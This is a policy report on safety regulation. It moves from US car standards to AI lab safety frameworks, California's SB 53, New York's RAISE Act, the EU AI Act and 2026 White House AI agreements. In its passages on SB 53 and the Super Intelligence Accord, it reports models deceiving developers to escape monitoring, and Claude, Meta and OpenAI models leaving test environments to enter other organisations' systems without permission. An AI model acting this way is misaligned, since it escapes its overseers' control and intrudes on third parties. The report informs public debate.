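The mandate also did harm. Airbags inflate with great force, and those on the passenger side could kill a small child sitting too close. By 2000 NHTSA had identified 158 people killed by airbags, 92 of them children. The manufacturers and the agency had known of the risk for decades, but the standard allowed gentler designs without requiring them. Congress ordered safer airbags in 1998. By comparison, NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved 42,856 lives by 2012.

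### How much the car standards achieved

In 1966, 4.57 people died in cars and light trucks for every 100 million miles travelled. By 2012 the rate had fallen to 0.82. The rate for passenger cars alone was 0.78 in 2024, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's estimate for all road deaths in 2025, including pedestrians and motorcyclists, is 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles.

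*Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015), written for NHTSA, estimated how much of the fall in the death rate was due to the vehicles. If cars had kept their 1960 technology and nobody had worn a belt, the rate would still have dropped to 1.96 by 2012 because of safer roads, better medical care, less drunk driving and other changes. By these figures, about 70 per cent of the fall since 1966 would have happened anyway.

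That percentage understates how useful the technology was. The death rate in 2012 was 0.82, but it would have been 1.96 without safety equipment, so the equipment and the people who used it cut deaths that year by 58 per cent. Kahane credits the equipment with saving 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

However, the federal standards must have saved fewer lives than the safety technology as a whole, though nobody knows exactly how many. An earlier NHTSA study covered 18 life-saving technologies that the agency's standards required in passenger cars. Manufacturers had introduced every one of them voluntarily before its standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars by then, so some would have spread without a law. Seat belts also saved far more people once states required drivers to wear them, so state laws account for some of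 the lives saved.

### Peltzman's argument about riskier driving

Peltzman went further in 1975, arguing that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, which cancels the benefit of the standards. In his analysis, the early rules had saved some people in cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall, with no clear reduction in total deaths.

It is plausible that safety devices make people drive less carefully, but the effect would have to be very large to cancel the whole benefit. If a device halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, crashes would have to double for as many drivers to die as before. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so even slightly less careful driving could harm them.

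Estimates of how well a device protects people in a crash cannot settle the question, because they may miss extra crashes caused by more careless driving. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested for this effect more directly by comparing American states as their seat belt laws came into force. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had claimed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The study covered only seat belts, so it does not rule out the effect for other devices.

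### The retreat from rules to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA largely gave up its original task of setting safety standards. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before they had to obey it, and the agency lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked in ordinary use, which was hard to supply for technology that manufacturers had not yet adopted. The agency did much better in cases about recalls and shifted its effort to recalls. It oversaw recalls of about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and more than 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

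The defects that recalls fix cause few accidents. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators blamed the condition of the vehicle for 130, or 2.4 per cent, and some of those vehicles were just old or badly maintained. Still, Mashaw and Harfst cite econometric work by Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva suggesting that recalling a vehicle model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent on average.

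NHTSA returned to writing major rules after 2002, usually because Congress told it to, but it mostly required what manufacturers were already doing. The clearest case is its 2007 rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Manufacturers had fitted the system to 29 per cent of their 2006 vehicles and planned to reach 71 per cent by 2011. The rule required it in practically all new vehicles by 2012, and 98 per cent of existing systems already met the technical standard. Mashaw and Harfst estimate that the industry would have reached that level without the rule between 2012 and 2015, so the rule brought the change forward by three years at most.

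Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had not retreated from rulemaking. He said the agency had continued to issue many rules, courts had not struck down an unusual share of them, and recalls had not risen after its court defeats. But his count shows that the agency's final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules matters less than what they change. Stability control supports their argument, though a rule that requires what the best manufacturers already do can still protect people who buy cheaper cars.

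### What made binding rules possible

Deaths gave reformers more public support when they came close together and had an obvious cause, as the elixir deaths did. Road deaths were far more numerous, but people had grown used to them and blamed drivers, so Nader had to persuade the public that car design was also at fault. An AI model is as easy to trace to its maker as a car or a medicine, but it may be harder to prove that the model caused a particular death.

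Officials also knew whom to regulate. They could trace the elixir through Massengill's shipping records. A few large manufacturers made most American cars, so one standard could change millions of vehicles without officials dealing with each driver. This advantage had limits, since manufacturers complied with the interlock rule but their customers got it repealed.

These companies also could not easily abandon the United States, their home market, and foreign competitors had to meet the same rules to sell there. A programmer in Amsterdam could improve an American encryption program and give it away online, but Americans could not get a car without seat belts that way. The companies had to fight the rules in Washington and in the courts, and the car makers could keep fighting for years because their older models were still legal to sell.

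## How labs' own safety policies became law in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union now require the largest AI labs to have a *safety framework*, which is a lab's own published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Lawmakers built on the labs' own practice, since labs began publishing these frameworks in 2023 as voluntary commitments. The labs still write most of the content themselves. They also don't need official approval to release a frontier model in any of the three places, whereas a drug company must satisfy the FDA before it can sell a new medicine.

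### The first frameworks and the Seoul pledges

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The three policies use different terms but work in much the same way. The lab names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and decides what test result would show that a model has it. If a model reaches that threshold, the lab adds safeguards before going further, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security to prevent theft of the model. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic also committed to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the safeguards in place.

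On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company chose for itself. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still published their first frameworks by the time of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft.

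### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislators tried to go further. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the process. A lab with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach that number.

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what the earlier bill would have required. A lab would have had to hire an outside auditor and plan its safeguards before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

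OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After legislators accepted some of Anthropic's suggested changes, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

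Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on the group's report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
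| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Lab must be able to do it | No duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Who updates the thresholds | A new state board | The Legislature, with official advice |
| Owners of large computing clusters | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

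SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a repeat offence if the model cost $500 million in computing to train. Those penalties would have applied only when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk, whereas a lab can owe the $1 million under SB 53 for failing to publish a document.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee. They dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was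 amended. Anthropic supported the bill, much of which required it to continue what it was already doing, since it already published a framework.

The final law, SB 53, did little to answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test confines the main duties to even fewer companies. A small lab with a dangerous specialised model falls outside SB 53, as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. The two differ in how much the state could demand of the companies they covered.

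### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A lab with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

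The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the lab's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model parameters against theft. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, has the full list. The law does not specify a threshold or a test. According to the committee, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage the risks.

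When a large lab releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The confidential summary matters because a lab may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it.

Labs have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But they have to report the theft of a frontier model's parameters only if it results in death or injury, by which time a report may come too late to help. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside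 a test designed to provoke it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill would have required large labs to put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have banned the release of any model that would create such a risk, and required a yearly outside audit.

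Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry as well. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that companies lobbied aggressively for a softer approach. It judged that the resulting law went no further in substance than California's.

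Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the stricter version will never apply. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the main provisions removed: the audits, the ban on releasing dangerous models and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

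In some ways New York's law is still stronger than California's. It gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. A large lab must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name its main owners and help pay for the office, which can write further rules. The wording of the framework duty is also slightly tighter. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them. A vague framework that satisfied California might therefore fall short in New York, but the law is not yet in force and no court has decided the question.

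### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Legislators added such rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that companies should regulate themselves under a code of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding duties that December. By then, only Anthropic had published its framework, out of the three labs with the earliest ones, so the frameworks could not have influenced the Act itself much.

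The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a lab to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market.

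The labs' frameworks had more influence on the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a lab that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's binding duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

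Labs that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework and to send the full version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They choose their own thresholds, as in California, but must assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also let outside evaluators test most new models.

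As of December 2026, the three laws compare as follows:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
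| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The European Union could fine a lab with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

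### When a lab raises its own threshold

Suppose a large lab tests whether its models help untrained people plan a biological attack. Without a model, 10 in 100 people complete the exercise. In its framework, the lab promises strict safeguards for any model that raises the number to 20 or more. A new model raises it to 25, and the safeguards would delay its release by four months.

If the lab releases the model anyway, it breaks its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. But the lab could raise its threshold from 20 to 30 before the release. California would require it to publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The lab would also have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, and it could not knowingly mislead the public about the danger. No official would have to agree that 30 was safe. The law also seems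 to let the lab release the model as soon as it changes the threshold, before it publishes the change.

New York will require much the same from January 2027. Its new office could demand more information about the change, but the Act sets no minimum threshold that a lab must respect.

In Europe, a lab that had signed the Code would have to explain the change and send the AI Office the new framework within five working days. The lab could not rely on its own number alone, because the Act separately requires it to reduce systemic risks. The Commission could test the model, decide that the safeguards were too weak and order the lab to improve them. The Commission might not act quickly, since its cases under the Digital Services Act have often taken a year and a half or longer.

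Labs change their frameworks, sometimes shortly before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep the overall risk from rising much. It also removed political persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by its most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Revisions can also make a framework stricter, as when Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

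The biggest retreat came in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a pause by one careful lab could leave the world less safe if others continued, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models instead. SB 53 did not prevent this, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described the older policy as voluntary. A lab can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state cannot enforce.

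### What the laws added to existing practice

Much of SB 53 wrote existing industry practice into law. According to the statute's findings, major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", and New York repeated the passage almost word for word. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires protocols every frontier developer already had. The summaries that labs must publish with a new model also resemble the "system cards" they had published for years.

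But some of the duties are new in law. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its framework faced only criticism. Now it can face a penalty, and it can't legally abolish the framework while it remains a large developer in California. The state also receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. Their value depends partly on what officials can do with them. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general ask for unredacted safety records. SB 53 lets labs black out trade secrets in what they publish and only requires them to keep the originals for five years. European officials have much broader power to demand information.

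California's whistleblower rules forbid retaliation against employees who warn officials or managers about a catastrophic risk, and they require large labs to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports that an employer has broken the law. In Europe, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

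An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a promise a lab has written itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's ability to help with cyberattacks as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

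Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a group like the Midas Project can complain about a lab but cannot seek penalties in court. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how many incidents labs have reported, because the reports are confidential. California's first yearly summary, which will not name the companies, will cover 2026 and is due only after 1 January 2027. New York's will follow a year later.

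### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump's administration wants a single national standard that puts few burdens on AI companies. Its allies in Congress tried to suspend state AI laws through a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband grants from those states.

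A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. Bullock noted that the final version dropped both passages and named only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. He still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The order does not cancel any state law. As Bullock explains, Congress can override state laws by statute, but a president can only direct federal officials. The task force would therefore have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. One argument is that state AI laws burden interstate trade too heavily. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from farms in other states, and said a state law is not invalid merely because it affects a national market. Bullock expects the state laws on frontier AI to survive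 such a challenge.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that online companies can now adapt their products to each state. AI companies can do this with many products, just as Apple could withdraw one backup setting only in Britain. But the argument is a weaker defence of SB 53, because a lab trains one model for the whole country and its framework governs that model everywhere. The pork decision is a better defence, because under it one state's rule may change how a company operates elsewhere.

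The threat to withhold money may achieve more than the lawsuits. Bullock cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of federal broadband funding could be at stake. California and New York can probably afford to lose their shares, but a poorer rural state might decide not to pass a similar law. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version had lost important requirements on safety and testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because legislators had already been reconsidering the law, which was not about catastrophic risk.

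Only Congress can quickly settle whether state AI laws will stand. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) includes the line "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would rule out laws like SB 53. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

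The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the federal law would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California and New York had both dropped audits, so labs could face a stricter rule under the federal law than under either state's.

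House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's limit on the states into a minimum standard, so that states could keep more protective laws. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes that version more likely to advance. For now SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law will take effect on schedule unless Congress or a court intervenes.

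### Whether to start from industry practice

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that a government that knows little about a new technology should start by making companies share what they know. The committee's analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Incident reports and published risk assessments could supply the evidence for better rules. California's experts compared AI labs with tobacco companies, which for decades hid what they knew about cancer.

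Starting from existing practice also makes a law easier to pass and to obey. Congress took this approach with the first car safety standards. A law can also require more of companies that lag behind. California's legislators found that not all developers reported enough about their models, and a voluntary pledge could not make them report more.

Critics reply that a lab decides what counts as dangerous, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A drug company also runs its own trials, but the FDA decides whether the results justify selling the drug. The labs have commercial reasons to be lenient with themselves. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees warned in an open letter that companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter in its analysis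 of SB 1047.

Requiring labs to comply with their own frameworks may even discourage ambitious promises, because the attorney general can more easily enforce a commitment to pause training at a precise threshold than a promise to "take appropriate measures". Frameworks must cover ten subjects, but this requirement does little to stop labs from covering them vaguely. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its Californian framework, which is consistent with this worry, though a company might also separate them simply to make compliance clearer.

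The critics are right about the content of the American laws, but the laws do give officials information and a power to punish that they did not have before, as supporters say. The argument that the laws are a first step depends on stricter ones following, and so far negotiations have removed most of the stricter provisions. Some legislators are trying to restore them. The New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), introduced in May, would make the state's new office set minimum standards for labs' frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, deals with outside verification that labs comply with their own frameworks.

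## Voluntary agreements between the White House and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

California, New York and the European Union have turned AI labs' promises into law, but the US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Since 2023, two presidents have obtained public commitments from AI companies on testing, security and audits. In that time, the federal government has imposed only one general safety requirement on the developers of the largest models, a reporting rule that lasted less than 15 months.

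### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden's White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later, including Nvidia and Apple. The companies promised to test new models for dangers before release, with help from outsiders, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model parameters from theft, and to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, to study harms such as bias, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

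The companies were already doing much of what they promised. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers in GPT-4, and published their main findings when it released the model in March 2023. In April it began paying people who reported security flaws. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not affect products already on sale. Meta had published the parameters of Llama 2 three days before the announcement, and could do the same with later models because the security promise covered only unreleased parameters. The promise to mark AI-generated sound and images went further than most companies' practice at the time.

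*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using public evidence for each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Apple, which had joined a year after the first seven companies, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model parameters.

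These scores depend on what companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company that guarded its models well but published nothing about it would score zero, even though there are good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed anything, since OpenAI was testing its models before it signed. The study's criticism of the agreement's design is better supported. The wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do, and the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public how they were doing.

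### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first commitments. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to the government. But it also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence, to require reports from AI labs. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's parameters and its safety test results. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

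The order did not require labs to get permission to train or release a model, and it set no safety standard for models to meet. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could do this without Congress, which would have had to vote to repeal a statute. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in use because California and New York put the same number in their laws.

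### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order of his own on advanced models, Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary review with AI developers. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
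2. Officials assess the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, using a classified set of tests. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.
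5. The developer releases the model more widely. It needs no licence, because the order expressly does not authorise one.

The review covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The threshold is also secret, so a developer can't tell from a published rule whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the review would also have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if it was too short to find the dangers. It added that collecting sensitive details of models on federal computers would give hackers a target.

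An earlier draft had asked for access 90 days ahead. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump shelved that draft, then signed a revised version less than two weeks later. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration could not keep putting off a framework. The revised version cut the period to 30 days but changed little else of substance. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow down product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. For a lab that releases a model every four months, a 90-day wait would be a serious delay. But the cut left officials with only a third of the time they had wanted for finding flaws, and the review was voluntary.

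Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although WIRED described them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with NIST that let it examine major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump's order added the classified threshold and the partners, and extended the offer to other developers. It returned to the idea behind Biden's order, that officials should know about dangerous models early, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a "full circle." The return is only partial, because Trump's order invites companies to report rather than compelling them to, as Biden's did.

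Officials had until 1 August to finish the tests and the framework. On 4 August, Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about its opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration had still not published the framework in early November and was refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell how many models the government had reviewed or what it had found.

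### What leading firms gain from a voluntary review

J. Benton Heath, a law professor at Temple University, thinks it is a mistake to ask only how such a review restricts companies. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, he argues that Trump could not have imposed a licence without a statute, so the review depends on companies agreeing to it, which they will do only if they gain something.

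According to Heath, the leading labs gain protection and standing. They have staked billions of dollars on AI and want the government's help against anything that might erode their lead. If they and officials decide together who gets a powerful model early, and for how long, the labs could control much of the market for it. They also "borrow the legitimacy of the state", which makes them look like the responsible companies in the industry. The order tells officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group, so the leading companies help write rules that their smaller rivals will have to live with. The White House also gains, because it can reward its friends with access and deny it to others without going through Congress or the usual rulemaking process.

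Some of the early reaction fits this account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the order, and the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. But an OpenAI executive said the company would also push for compulsory evaluations of advanced systems. Heath takes this as further evidence that large companies want to shut out competitors. This reading makes the theory hard to test, because a lab's support for either voluntary or compulsory rules would count as evidence for it.

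The argument is strongest on access and weaker on competition between labs. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that need better protection, and these want to use models rather than build them. A small developer can still release its own model without joining the review. It would be at a real disadvantage only if the government found a way to punish companies that stayed out. That is possible, since the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models only ten days after it signed the order. Heath also accepts that the order may have no effect.

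### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during tests. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that some industry leaders were asking for regulation, but that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act.

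On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

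The text of the Accord is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. Each company should:

- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
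- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The Accord contains no penalty and names no one to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to let outside auditors check them. A company that falsely claimed in public to have kept the promise might still face a case for deceiving customers or investors, but one that missed a commitment and said so would face only criticism.

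The Accord had no dates. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the force had agreed with the six companies, listed in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Beside each is what companies were already doing:

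| Deadline | Commitment | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Leading labs had safety teams, and California requires large developers to set up internal checks |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Outside groups tested some labs' models but rarely audited their controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Published safety frameworks describe controls, often without dates |
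| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Labs set their own thresholds and safeguards in their frameworks |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying | OpenAI had had a board committee on safety since 2024 |

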